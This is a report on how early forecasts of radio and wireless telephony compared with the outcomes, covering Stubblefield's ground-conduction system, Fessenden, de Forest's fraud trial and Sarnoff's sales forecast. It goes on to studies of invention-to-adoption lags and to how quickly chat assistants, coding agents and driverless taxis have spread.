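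In March Stubblefield took the equipment to Washington. Fawcett (1902) reported in *The Latest Advance in Wireless Telephony*, published in Scientific American, that speech and music had carried several hundred yards on land. Stubblefield also reached a steamer anchored several hundred feet from the bank of the Potomac, where the operators dropped their wires into the water. Speech was sometimes indistinct until he added stronger batteries.

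Tests in a Philadelphia park followed in late May and early June. The company selling his stock collected the press notices on a promotional page, the New York Herald's *Wireless Telephony* (1902). Three newspapers variously gave the distance as a quarter of a mile to a mile, a little over a mile, and a mile and a half. Edwin Houston of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society, considered the ground tests "fairly successful", by far the most cautious verdict on the page. Some of the other tests used a bare wire lying on the ground or in the river, so they really demonstrated a cheap telephone line.

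### What became of the company

The Wireless Telephone Company of America had a nominal capital of $5 million and sold its one-dollar shares for 25 cents. Its advertisement in the Boston Globe, *Wireless Telephone Company of America* (1902), appeared on 22 June. It told readers to expect earnings equal to Bell Telephone's, noted that Bell's first investors had made more than 2,000%, and announced that the share price would rise after 1 July. It also listed Stubblefield as a director, although he had resigned on 19 June because he suspected the promoters of fraud.

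He had some reason to. Murray State University's *Back on the Farm*, an excerpt from a biography, puts his cash payments at $800 or more and describes his shares as worthless. His contract gave the company the rights to the invention, so he left the equipment in New York and went home. That summer the company merged with one promoting a very similar system by Archie Frederick Collins of Philadelphia.

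The system might have been useful over short distances. A telephone company in Charleston, South Carolina, planned to use it to reach the islands offshore, but the service never opened. According to *Telephoning Without Wires* (Our Wonderful Progress, 1902), the company's president had spent $25,000 on undersea cables in one winter and thought the wireless equivalent would have cost $2,500. Collins also described two families 1,500 feet apart who could not get permission to run a wire across railroad land.

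Collins went on trial in New York in November 1912, charged with using the mail to defraud investors. The government alleged that his demonstrators had secretly used a ground wire and had orders to keep conversations short because the transmitter would overheat (The New York Times, *Say Wireless Had a Wire*, 1912).

Stubblefield had gone back to an earlier idea, a system that needed no connection to the ground, and he patented it in 1908. That year he told a Kentucky newspaper that he could send messages "any distance", but he never sold that system either.

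### Why the range could not grow

Stubblefield's 1902 transmitter drove a voice current between rods in the ground. The current spread out through the soil, and a very small part of it passed the listener's rods, where it produced a voltage that worked the earphone. Engineers call this ground conduction. In evenly conducting soil, and at distances much greater than the gap between the rods, the voltage falls with the cube of the distance.

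His later system used induction. A changing current in one large coil creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in a second coil, as in a transformer. This field also falls with the cube of the distance. A coil gives off some radio waves as well, and these fall much more slowly. At a distance r in the plane of a small coil, the strengths of the two fields are

near field = NIA/(4πr³)

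radiated field = πNIA/(λ²r)

where N is the number of turns, I the current, A the coil's area and λ the wavelength. The two are equal when r is λ/2π. Stubblefield fed the voice current straight into the coil, without a carrier wave. At a typical voice frequency of 1,000 cycles a second, the wavelength is 186 miles, so the fields are equal at about 30 miles. At one mile the radiated field is only about a thousandth of the near field. It grows with the square of the frequency, so the 50,000 cycles of Fessenden's alternator would make it 2,500 times stronger for the same current in the same coil.

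At ten times the distance, the near field falls to a thousandth of its strength, so the sender needs 1,000 times the current to make up for it. A radiated field falls only to a tenth, so ten times the current is enough. Power rises with the square of the current, so the difference in power is even larger.

| Increase in distance | Current needed, near field | Current needed, radiated field | Power needed, near field | Power needed, radiated field |
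|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 2 times | 64 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 times | 1 million times | 100 times |

Real radio does somewhat worse than this, because the ground absorbs part of the wave and static can drown it out.

Stubblefield's children signed statements about two of his induction tests in early 1904, with enough detail to apply the rule. On 23 January, a coil 26 feet across with 40 turns sent harp music 600 feet. On 4 February, a coil 40 feet across with 42 turns sent speech and music 1,269 feet. The distance had slightly more than doubled, which by itself would have cut the signal to about a ninth. But the coils were also larger. Multiplying turns by area gives a figure 2.5 times as high for the new transmitting coil as for the old one, and about eight times as high for the new receiving coil as for the pair it replaced. At the same current,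 these changes would have increased the signal about 21 times, more than enough to make up for the added distance.

So he gained distance by using more wire. The two coils in the February test contained about 8,500 feet of wire, while an ordinary two-wire telephone line over the same distance would have needed about 2,500 feet. To reach ten miles with those coils, he would have had to raise the current by a factor of about 72,000 and the power by a factor of about five billion.

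In the January statement, the children wrote that neither they nor their father knew whether the device used electromagnetic waves. By February, their father claimed that it did, and that it was "practical for great distances".

### What a careful observer could have checked in 1902

Hertz had published the mathematics of both fields in 1889. Grant, summarizing Fessenden's patent in 1907, explained that too low a frequency produces electric and magnetic effects but practically no radiation, and that only waves carry energy a great distance. But a visitor might not have known which theory to apply, because Stubblefield kept his transmitter in a closed box.

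A visitor could still have tested whether the device used ground conduction or radio waves without knowing what was in the box. A listener could have walked away from the transmitter until the voice became too faint to follow, then repeated the walk after Stubblefield doubled the current. With ground conduction, the range would have grown by only about a quarter, because it increases with the cube root of the current, and the cube root of 2 is 1.26. With radio waves, it could have nearly doubled. None of the published accounts describes anyone trying this test.

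The signal the reporter heard in the woods should have been about 44 times weaker at a mile than at 500 yards, but he heard no difference. Wet ground or a buried pipe could have carried the current unusually well, or the spot may have been closer to the house than Stubblefield said. Measuring the distance would have helped settle the question.

The distances achieved also gave reason to doubt Stubblefield's prediction. In January he expected a more powerful transmitter to reach several miles "in a short time". By June the longest distance in his company's own publicity was a mile and a half. Earlier experiments with ground conduction had run into similar limits. Fawcett wrote that Alexander Graham Bell had heard a clock through the ground from half a mile away in 1877. About five years later Bell sent a buzzing sound four miles along the Potomac but had little success with speech.

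Fawcett repeated a claim that earth currents were more powerful than Marconi's waves, and in the next sentence he wrote that Stubblefield's system used Hertzian waves too. Readers of Scientific American would have had trouble learning from him that the two methods were different.

Judging inventors by the quality of their demonstrations would have misled an investor. Fessenden's test of 1900 and Stubblefield's demonstration both covered a mile, but Fessenden's was noisy, while Stubblefield's listeners could hear whispers. The investor would probably have preferred Stubblefield, although only Fessenden's method could go much farther. Even the right test would have given no indication of how long Fessenden would need.

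### The handout at Brant Rock

Fessenden predicted broadcasting at the Brant Rock demonstration of December 1906. Radio World's *Dec. 21, 1906* (2016) prints a typed handout for the guests, from his papers in the North Carolina state archives. The handout recommends radio for sending news, stock quotations, music and race reports across a city, because one transmitter could serve "ten thousand subscribers as easily as" a few. The company proposed to build stations in large cities in America and abroad.

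Grant's remark about sending news and music to subscribers uses nearly the same words, so he probably took it from the handout.

The handout correctly predicted how radio would be used and, in principle, the method, since broadcasters did transmit voices on continuous waves. It gave no date, but a proposal to build stations suggests a wait of years rather than decades, and Fessenden's company never built one for this purpose. The figure of ten thousand subscribers was also very modest, and American broadcasting had passed that audience by early 1922. Fessenden also had no way to make listeners pay, as a subscription service would require.

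Fessenden's backers were already tired of forecasts. In September 1906 Hay Walker had telegraphed to ask what he had actually accomplished with the radiotelephone, adding "No prediction." After the demonstration Fessenden concentrated almost entirely on private calls, according to the website United States Early Radio History. That was reasonable when the only likely buyer was a telephone company, but it meant nobody was working on the plan in the handout.

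### De Forest's promises and his trial

Lee de Forest's forecasts helped sell stock. His Radio Telephone Company began in 1907 with a capital of $2 million, and its shares reached $30 after the Navy put his radiotelephones on the fleet that sailed around the world. An officer from the battleship Missouri later testified that the equipment had been very unsatisfactory (reported in *Telephone Failed to Work*, Utah Digital Newspapers).

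Police arrested de Forest in California in March 1912 on a federal charge of misusing the mails (*Lee De Forest Under Arrest*, Atlanta Constitution, 1912), and his trial opened in New York in November 1913. The prosecutor cited de Forest's claim that a human voice would cross the Atlantic "before many years" and called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading" (Archer, *History of Radio to 1926*, 1938). The indictment described his audion as worthless.

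Less than two years after the trial, AT&T's engineers at Arlington used banks of improved triodes to send speech to Paris, showing that the prosecutor had been wrong about both transatlantic speech and the tube.

AT&T had bought telephone rights to the audion a few months before the trial. By de Forest's account, which Archer repeats, the lawyer who arranged the purchase gave his word as a gentleman that he was not acting for AT&T. If so, neither the court nor de Forest knew of the best evidence that the tube was valuable.

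The fraud case against de Forest was mostly about money and did not depend on whether speech could cross an ocean, judging by the government's opening argument in the New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913). The sales agents kept half or more of what investors paid. The company allegedly continued to claim it was prospering after the Navy dropped its equipment, and paid 12% dividends from the sale of new shares. The jury convicted two of the company's directors and acquitted de Forest, though the judge advised him to find an ordinary job.

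De Forest was therefore right about the Atlantic, but his company could not fulfill the prediction. A shareholder in 1907 needed the company's own radiotelephones to work within a few years, and they used arcs that could not have carried a voice to Europe. The successful test required money and tubes that the company did not have. Regular transatlantic telephone service opened only in 1927, twenty years after he founded the company.

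### Sarnoff's radio music box

David Sarnoff's forecast is the most famous of the five, and the only one with sales figures. The text that Archer printed describes a "Radio Music Box" with a loudspeaker and a switch to select among several wavelengths. It would sit on a table in the living room and receive concerts, lectures and baseball scores from a transmitter 25 to 50 miles away. Selling the boxes to one million families at $75 each would bring in $75 million.

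Sarnoff equated one million families with 7% of American families because he thought there were 15 million in total. There were about 24 million by 1920, so he was predicting about 4%.

In March 1920 the president of General Electric asked Sarnoff for a sales estimate, and Sarnoff forecast a million sets in three years. The table compares his figures with the RCA returns that Archer gives and with Caldwell's count of sets sold by the whole industry.

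| Year | Sarnoff's forecast, sets | Sarnoff's forecast, revenue | RCA's revenue | Sets sold, whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1922) | 100,000 | $7.5 million | $11 million | 100,000 |
| Second (1923) | 300,000 | $22.5 million | $22.5 million | 550,000 |
| Third (1924) | 600,000 | $45 million | $50 million | 1.5 million |
| Total | 1 million | $75 million | $83.5 million | 2.15 million |

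The revenue forecast was only 10% too low, even though it was made before the product existed. However, Archer describes RCA's revenue as coming from home sets, which can't be quite right. Caldwell puts the retail value of all finished sets sold in 1922 at $5 million, less than half of what RCA supposedly earned from them. RCA's figures probably include tubes and parts, so they do not show how many music boxes it sold.

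Sarnoff's own company, RCA, was not counting on the boom. In *A Young Man Named Sarnoff*, Lang recalled auditing RCA in the summer of 1920 and finding that its 1921 budget assumed a future in transoceanic messages.

Sarnoff wrongly expected receiver sales to pay for the programs, with some help from transmitter sales and a company magazine. RCA later asked a committee whether it could support broadcasting without advertising, and the answer was "There is no way!", according to a biography quoted on United States Early Radio History.

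The date of the original memo is also in doubt. Sarnoff said he wrote it in 1915, but Archer dated it to 1916. The historian Louise Benjamin, whose research Haskins summarizes in *Radio Music Box Memo*, found the detailed text only in a 28-page report from January 1920. She also found a short note from 8 November 1916, in which Sarnoff reminded his superior, Edward Nally, of a "music box scheme" they had discussed. In a 1922 letter, Sarnoff quoted two sentences from what he said was a 1915 memo, but three years later a researcher searching the files on his behalf could not find it.

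In his reply, which also survives, Nally wrote that the company should "at once take steps to protect our interests". Popular accounts such as PBS's *About Sarnoff* instead say he quickly rejected the idea.

The date affects how much credit Sarnoff deserves for foresight. In 1915 New York had no daily broadcasting. By November 1916 de Forest had been playing records from the Bronx for weeks, and Sarnoff, who worked in the same city, may simply have recognized a good idea. The sales forecast does not have this problem, because he made it in 1920, months before KDKA opened. It is also the part that can be checked against figures.

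### Three ways a forecast turned out

Most of these forecasts predicted the right use but a method that could not scale, predicted the right method but the wrong date, or were sceptical and soon proved wrong.

| Forecast | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stubblefield, 1901–1902: news from one station to every home | Others did it with radio from 1920 | Right use, method that could not scale |
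| Brant Rock handout, 1906: news and music to 10,000 subscribers | Regular broadcasting began 14 years later, without subscribers | Right method, wrong date |
| De Forest, from 1907: speech across the Atlantic before many years | AT&T's test in 1915, regular service in 1927 | Right method, wrong date for his investors |
| De Forest's prosecutor, 1913: the same claim is absurd | AT&T's test in 1915 | Scepticism soon refuted |
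| Sarnoff, 1920: a million sets in three years | Revenue 11% above the forecast by 1924 | Right, except about who would pay |

The first two outcomes are easy to confuse at the time, because in both cases an inventor has a working demonstration and a plan that sounds too ambitious. Stubblefield needed a thousand times the current for every tenfold increase in distance, and better engineering could not change that. Fessenden, by contrast, needed a stronger alternator and a way to control more power with a voice. Both problems were hard, but no law of physics ruled out a solution, and other people solved them.

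The prosecutor made the reverse mistake by taking the failures of de Forest's equipment and company as evidence that the goal itself was ridiculous, when an AT&T engineer in 1913 could have told him it was not.

Sarnoff had a much easier task than the others. By 1920 several people had broadcast music and factories could make good tubes, so he had to estimate only how many people would buy a receiver. Even then, forecasters tended to guess too low. In 1922 *Radio Broadcast* suggested that the country might stop at six million receivers if people bought them as they had bought phonographs, or at ten million if radios became as common as cars. Sarnoff reported more than 7.5 million homes with radios in a lecture published in *The Radio Industry* (Bucher, Harbord and colleagues, 1928). The 1930 census count was already above ten million.

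### Which predictions people remember

Five forecasts are too few to show how well people predicted radio, and they are not a fair sample. People remembered them because later events made them interesting, and had no such reason to remember predictions that never came true. Sarnoff became president of RCA, and RCA supplied Archer with the text of the memo. Murray put up a monument to Stubblefield in 1930, and in 1991 the governor of Kentucky proclaimed him the true inventor of radio.

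Good forecasts can also be forgotten. In January 1905 Eugene Lyle wrote in the magazine World's Work that a lone rancher in Arizona might one day get the latest news on a pocket receiver, and that millions of these receivers might come into use. Few histories mention him. The Brant Rock handout was so little known that Radio World's *This December Brings a Big Radio Anniversary* (2006) said Fessenden had probably never imagined broadcasting. Radio World printed the handout ten years later.

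Even the forecasters' own memories are unreliable. The day after the Brant Rock test, Fessenden wrote in his report to Walker that Arthur Kennelly of Harvard had been unable to come. But in 1932 he listed Kennelly among the guests, and later histories do the same.

People are especially likely to keep repeating stories about foolish sceptics, and to embellish them. After quoting the prosecutor, Futility Closet's *Collared* (2008) says that de Forest sent his own voice from Arlington to the Eiffel Tower two years later, but AT&T ran that test, in 1915.

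Sceptics who were right are harder to find. Robert Stephenson, the assistant prosecutor who opened the government's case against de Forest, had opened its case against Collins a year earlier, before the same judge. Both defendants had promised investors a wireless telephone. Speech did cross the Atlantic on de Forest's invention, after AT&T had improved it, and writers still quote the prosecution's scorn. Hardly anyone quotes what Stephenson told the jury about Collins's telephone, which never became a business.

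## Radio compared with other inventions

*Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) lists 35 inventions and the time each took to reach the market. The list includes Fessenden's wireless telephone, but Collins's was ineligible because every entry needed a date of first commercial use.

Lists like this can help show whether radio was unusually slow. But researchers measure to different endpoints, such as the first sale, the first profitable year, or the technology's arrival in a particular country. An average for one interval is little help in judging radio's lag over another.

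### From invention to first sale

The economist Enos measured the time from when someone first conceived a product in roughly its commercial form to its first commercial application or sale. The average was 13.6 years, but a few very slow inventions raise that figure, including the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyrocompass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53). The median was 8 years, and the middle half of the inventions took between 5 and 13.

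Enos reasoned that getting an invention to market involves many separate steps. If the steps take random and independent amounts of time, their total should roughly follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. His figures don't fit one, because a bell curve with their average of 13.6 years and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16.3 years would imply that a fifth of inventions went on sale before they were invented. With data this lopsided, the median and the middle half are better guides than the average.

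Radio took 19½ years to go from Fessenden's patent application to KDKA's first broadcast, longer than 29 of the 35 inventions on Enos's list took. But Enos's own entries for radio look typical.

| Entry | Invention | First commercial use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless telegraph | Hertz, 1889 | Marconi, 1897 | 8 years |
| Wireless telephone | Fessenden, 1900 | National Electric Signaling Company, 1908 | 8 years |
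| Triode | De Forest, 1907 | De Forest's company, 1914 | 7 years |
| Radio (oscillator) | De Forest, 1912 | Westinghouse, 1920 | 8 years |

The last three entries overlap slightly and together cover the twenty years from 1900 to 1920. Enos split one long delay into three short ones, each ending with something a company could sell. That is reasonable for a study of inventions, but listeners had to wait through all three before they could hear a radio program. The dates are also debatable, because Fessenden's radiotelephones and de Forest's triodes were both for sale years before the dates in the table, so two of these lags could be much shorter.

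Enos thought that electronic inventions had taken the longest. Television took 22 years, but his radio entries give the idea no support.

A later compilation, Klein's *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977), used a stricter endpoint, counting the years until a product's annual profits covered its annual expenses. Nine inventions studied by the Battelle research institute averaged 18.2 years, and seven projects at the chemical company Monsanto averaged 12. Klein concluded that 10 to 25 years was normal for a major invention.

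Some of the difference from Enos arises because the lists use different end points. Both start the photocopying process in 1937, but Enos stops in 1950, after 13 years, and the Battelle list stops in 1959, after 22. Klein was also Monsanto's director of licensing and was arguing for long patent terms, which are easier to defend if inventions take a long time to become profitable. He wrote that less than half of 20 major chemical inventions had taken under ten years, but eleven of the 20 in his own table did.

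Klein also rejected the popular idea that innovation was speeding up. The three Battelle inventions completed since 1960 averaged 19 years, slightly more than the whole group. Three cases are too few to settle the question, especially when one of them, the heart pacemaker, took 32 years.

### From invention to other countries

Evidence of acceleration is stronger for the time an invention takes to spread around the world. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) used two centuries of data to estimate this time for 25 technologies, not including radio, in 139 countries.

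Records often begin years after a technology reached a country, so the economists inferred its arrival from the shape of the growth in its use. Leaving out adjustments for income and wages, their equation has the form

ln(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years the technology took to reach the country. The constant a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology, b is a steady trend, and c sets the size of the early burst of growth. The last term grows at a rate of c/(t − τ − D) a year, quickly at first and then more slowly.

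The telephone, for example, is dated to 1876. In 1926, a country with a lag of 10 years would have had telephones for 40 years, and the last term would be growing at c/40 a year. A country with a lag of 40 years would have had them for only 10 years, and the term would be growing at c/10, four times as fast. The bend in each country's curve therefore indicates when the telephone arrived, even if nobody recorded the first one. The method fails when the records cover only the later, nearly straight part of the curve. About 65% of the estimates were precise and plausible enough to use.

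The average lag was 42 years and the median 37. A tenth of the lags were 8 years or less, and another tenth were 82 or more. The average was 49 years for the telephone, 14 for the cellphone and 6 for the internet. The overall average depends on which technologies and countries researchers include. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, an earlier draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008), gave an average of 47 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries.

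Newer inventions arrived sooner, and the delay shrank most in poorer countries. According to the fitted trend, an invention made a century later took about half as long to reach Western countries and about a third as long to reach others. For an invention of 1901, the trend gives a typical lag of 20 years in the West and 33 elsewhere. Regular broadcasting reached the United States 19½ years after Fessenden's application and Britain 21½ years after it, so radio was about average by this measure. But the comparison is loose, because the trend explains only about a quarter of the variation among Western countries. Many of the lags also measure how long a working product took to reach other countries, while most of radio's lag was the time needed to make a product that worked.

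Countries also differ in how much they use a technology after it arrives. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) note that a count of adopters treats a company the same whether one worker uses a technology or all of them do. Similarly, a count of radio households treats a crystal set with one earphone the same as a console in the living room. When Comin and Mestieri measured the amount of use instead, they found a wider gap between rich and poor countries for newer technologies. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones.

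The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extended this work in its 2026 report. The chapter *How do new technologies diffuse?* says that new technologies are spreading faster and that the gap in use has begun to narrow for the most recent ones. Its estimates come from a working paper of the same title by the economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, who added six technologies to the original list. The average lag hardly changed, at 41 years. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks took 7 years on average and fourth-generation (4G) networks took 2, but solar power took 56.

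Some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of starting dates. The economists date 4G to 2009, when a commercial service opened in Norway, and 3G to its public launch in Japan, so the lags leave out the years of development. By the same rule, radio would start with KDKA in 1920, leaving out the two decades before it. By contrast, they date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and get an average lag of 37 years. In nearly every country the lag for electric cars is between 33 and 40 years, which puts their arrival at around 2010, the year the data series for them begins.

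The narrowing gap in use is also less certain than it looks. Fink and colleagues measured the use of mobile networks by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The same measure for radio would have counted everyone within range of a station in 1923, when the Census Bureau estimated that only 400,000 homes had a receiver.

WIPO cites a study by Van den Bulte of how households adopted 31 electrical products introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to nearly every home. By the 1980s this took about half as long. Radio took close to twenty years to go from 10% to 90% of households, so it was slow even for its time.

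The studies can disagree about acceleration and still both be right, because Klein measured how long companies took to make an invention profitable, while the later studies measured how fast finished products spread.

| Study | Interval | Typical lag | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | Invention to first commercial use | Median 8 years | 19½ years to KDKA |
| Klein, Battelle cases | Invention to a year of breaking even | Average 18.2 years | No clear date |
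| Comin and Mestieri | Invention to arrival in a country | Median 37 years | 19½ years in the US, 21½ in Britain |
| Fink and colleagues | Invention to arrival in a country | Median 36 years | Same as above |

### Poor first versions and slow deployment

Many other inventions, like radio, were successfully demonstrated long before they were widely used. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at major technological advances and found that the first version almost always had very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable needed a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. According to the group, first versions are usually impractical because engineers trying to reach a milestone sacrifice everything that doesn't help them reach it.

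The 12-watt transmitter at Brant Rock fits this description. The post also says experts tend to disagree about whether something will work until it does, as Fleming and Fessenden did about the alternator.

Progress also tends to speed up after the first version of an invention. The intensity of the brightest artificial light sources doubled about every ten years before the laser, and every six months for more than fifteen years after it. Radio fits this pattern only on average. Its range grew 500-fold between Brant Rock and the Arlington tests, equivalent to doubling every year for nine years, but most of the increase came after 1912.

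The post did not test these patterns systematically and put the chance that at least one was mostly wrong at about 50%. The examples came mainly from a project on sudden jumps in progress, so they favor inventions with an obvious first version. The atomic bomb is a clear exception, since the first one was already a usable weapon.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse several kinds of delay. He says in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Publicity follows its own, much faster cycle. A well-engineered software product typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, and hardware takes longer. A technology has to be in large-scale use for more than 50 years before it reshapes the economy.

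Radio research took about as long as Brooks would expect, with 15 years between Fessenden's first speech transmission and the Arlington tests. But radio, a hardware product, reached half of American households in 10½ years, well under his 20. Some software has also spread faster than he would expect. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users by the middle of 2023, less than a year after its release. Brooks supports his figures with examples, such as Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He doesn't define mass adoption or say how he chose the examples. His scales are more useful for separating the delays than for estimating how long each will last.

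### How to forecast from many lags

A single case like radio can show that a delay of a certain length is possible, but not how likely it is. Adding radio's 19½ years to Enos's list leaves the median at 8 years. To estimate probabilities, forecasters can use reference-class forecasting, in which they start with how long many similar cases took and then adjust for what they know about the case at hand.

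A forecaster in 1901 who had read Fessenden's patent application and had Enos's 1962 list would first estimate that commercial broadcasting would begin in about 1909, because half of the inventions on the list took 8 years or less. Using the list is slightly circular because it includes four radio entries, but removing them leaves the median unchanged.

The forecaster also knows that nobody has an alternator fast enough for Fessenden's transmitter. One way to allow for this is to assume two waits in a row, one for the missing component and one for the product that uses it. If each wait is equally likely to be any of the 35 lags, the median of the 1,225 (35 × 35) possible totals is 18 years.

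| Forecast made in 1901 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 1906 | 1909 | 1914 |
| One component missing | 1914 | 1919 | 1932 |

KDKA opened in 1920, close to the second forecast, but the match is partly luck. The alternator actually took about five years, and the amplifier, which a reader in 1901 might not have thought of, held radio up longest. A forecaster who counted both would have added a third wait and predicted a later date. The waits could also overlap, or one invention could solve two problems at once, as the triode did. The more dependable conclusion is that a missing component should push the forecast back by years and make it much less precise.

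Two of the Battelle inventions show the same effect. The videotape recorder, which needed only existing technology, took six years. The pacemaker took 32 years, and Klein considered the lack of suitable electronics and materials its most serious obstacle, ahead of the war and opposition from doctors.

The forecast should also change as time passes. By the middle of 1915, 14 years after the application, there was still no regular broadcasting industry. Only six inventions on the list took longer than 14 years, and half of those took more than 40. Someone relying on the list alone would then have expected broadcasting in about 1941. But the 1915 Arlington tests showed that the missing components were now available, which was a good reason to count from 1915 instead. The list then gives a median date of 1923 and a middle range of 1920 to 1928.

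Radio's own history is most useful for adjustments like these, because it shows a forecaster which delays to look for.

### What the lists leave out

The most serious problem that better arithmetic can't fix is that lists of lags usually contain only successes. Enos chose his oil-refining processes because they had been very successful, and every product on his longer list eventually reached the market. An investor can therefore use the lists to estimate how long a successful invention is likely to take, but not to judge whether an invention will succeed.

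Looking only at successful inventions can greatly overstate the chance that a new one will reach the market quickly. Suppose that 60 out of 100 demonstrated inventions eventually reach the market, and half of those do so within 8 years. Based on the successes alone, a new invention would seem to have a 50% chance of being on sale within 8 years, but the real chance is 30%.

Hindsight also affects the starting dates. Enos admitted that picking the one invention behind an innovation was "quite arbitrary". He and Klein both say crease-resistant fabric reached the market in 1932, but Enos counts from 1918 and gets 14 years, while Klein counts from 1929 and gets 3. For the fluorescent lamp, Enos counted from a French physicist's work in 1859. He could pick that work out from the many experiments of the 1850s only because fluorescent lamps went on sale in 1938.

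Leaving out inventions that have not yet been adopted causes a different error: it makes recent progress look fast. All eight inventions on Enos's list from after 1935 took 13 years or less, but he published in 1962, so the list could not have included a 1937 invention that needed 40 years. The WIPO figures have the same limit. Their mobile-network data end in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years for a technology dated to 2009. The bias is probably small here, since 4G has spread widely, but it could be large for a technology that has reached only a few countries.

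Statisticians deal with this by keeping unfinished cases in the count for as long as they have been observed. Suppose five inventions appear in the same year. Ten years later, three have reached the market, after 3, 5 and 8 years, and two have not. The finished cases average 5.3 years, but it took 8 years for more than half of the five to reach the market, and nobody can calculate the true average yet. To use this method, someone has to list the inventions when they first appear, before anyone knows which will work.

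## How long AI capabilities have taken to reach wide use

Most AI products are only a few years old, so any list of them will include many that have not yet reached wide use. Chat assistants, coding agents, driverless taxis and software that reads medical images each have a known date for a demonstration and for a first product, but only chat assistants have clearly reached half of their potential users. All four are famous, so they are not a fair sample of AI research. They are useful because people made public forecasts about them early on, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

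In this report, radio reached mass adoption when half of households had one, because families shared a set. People mostly use AI on their own, so a general AI product reaches mass adoption when half of a country's adults use it, and a specialist tool when half of the profession does.

### Chat assistants

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next). GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write plausible news stories after seeing a few examples. OpenAI opened it to selected developers in June, and small companies soon sold writing tools that ran on it. Few other people used it. It continued a piece of text instead of following instructions, so a question might produce a list of more questions.

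OpenAI then trained its models with examples of good answers and human ratings. On 30 November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, it released a chat version, ChatGPT, on a free website.

According to The Atlantic, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users in five days. The employees underestimated demand even though they knew the product better than anyone else and were predicting only one week ahead.

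The next miss, by contrast, was an overestimate. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives OpenAI's figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. The first figure dates from November 2023, so the number had doubled about every eight months. At that rate, ChatGPT would have passed a billion around the end of 2025. It had 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. On 28 July, seven months after OpenAI's target date, The Information reported that it was close to a billion.

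OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, about 50% more than a year earlier. The recap calls this a "collective" total, which may cover more than ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced its first billion, it also referred to active users of "our models". A weekly user may have asked only one question that week. Even so, one company's products reached about 15% of the world's population less than four years after ChatGPT launched.

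### Coding agents

AI first helped programmers by completing their lines of code. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, appeared as a preview in June 2021 and went on sale a year later. A coding agent does more of the job by reading the files in a software project, editing them, running the tests, and repeating these steps until the tests pass or it stops without success.

In October 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published SWE-bench, a test of 2,294 real problems from open-source projects. The best model they tried solved about 2%. In March 2024, a startup called Cognition announced an agent, Devin, that solved about 14% of a sample of these problems without help. Devin is a reasonable choice for the first demonstration, although it failed on most of the problems. Cognition put it on general sale nine months later, in December 2024, for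 $500 a month. Anthropic released a preview of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's agent, Codex, followed in May.

OpenAI reported more than 2 million weekly users for Codex, probably around spring 2026, since ChatGPT had over 900 million at the time. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million, according to a Chinese technology report, 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). The combined figure doesn't show how fast Codex alone grew. Those 35 million were still only about 3% of OpenAI's weekly users.

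A better comparison would be with the number of programmers, but good surveys are hard to find. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 of them in mid-2025. Roughly 31% used agents at work at least occasionally, and 38% had no plans to start. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical. The survey also came before most of the growth in Codex, and more than half of programmers may well use agents by now.

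The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That October he said the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. It can't have been true of the whole profession by then if most programmers were not yet using agents. Amodei was describing his own company, and people who applied his forecast to the whole economy expected the change much too early.

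Programmers also misjudged how much AI helped them. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. METR later repeated the trial with newer tools, and the results suggested that AI saved time, but many programmers refused to do any tasks without AI, so METR could not make a fair comparison.

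### Driverless taxis

Cars could drive themselves long before anyone sold a ride in one. In 2005 five vehicles finished the US Defense Department's 132-mile desert race, and Google began testing cars on public roads in 2009. The demonstration closest to a taxi ride came in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype without a steering wheel.

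Google's project became a company called Waymo, which began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, nearly always with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a service to the general public with nobody behind the wheel. First commercial use therefore came just over three years after the demonstration, or five years after it if only the driverless public service counts.

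Two forecasts about self-driving cars were far too optimistic. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides began in June 2025, in part of Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat.

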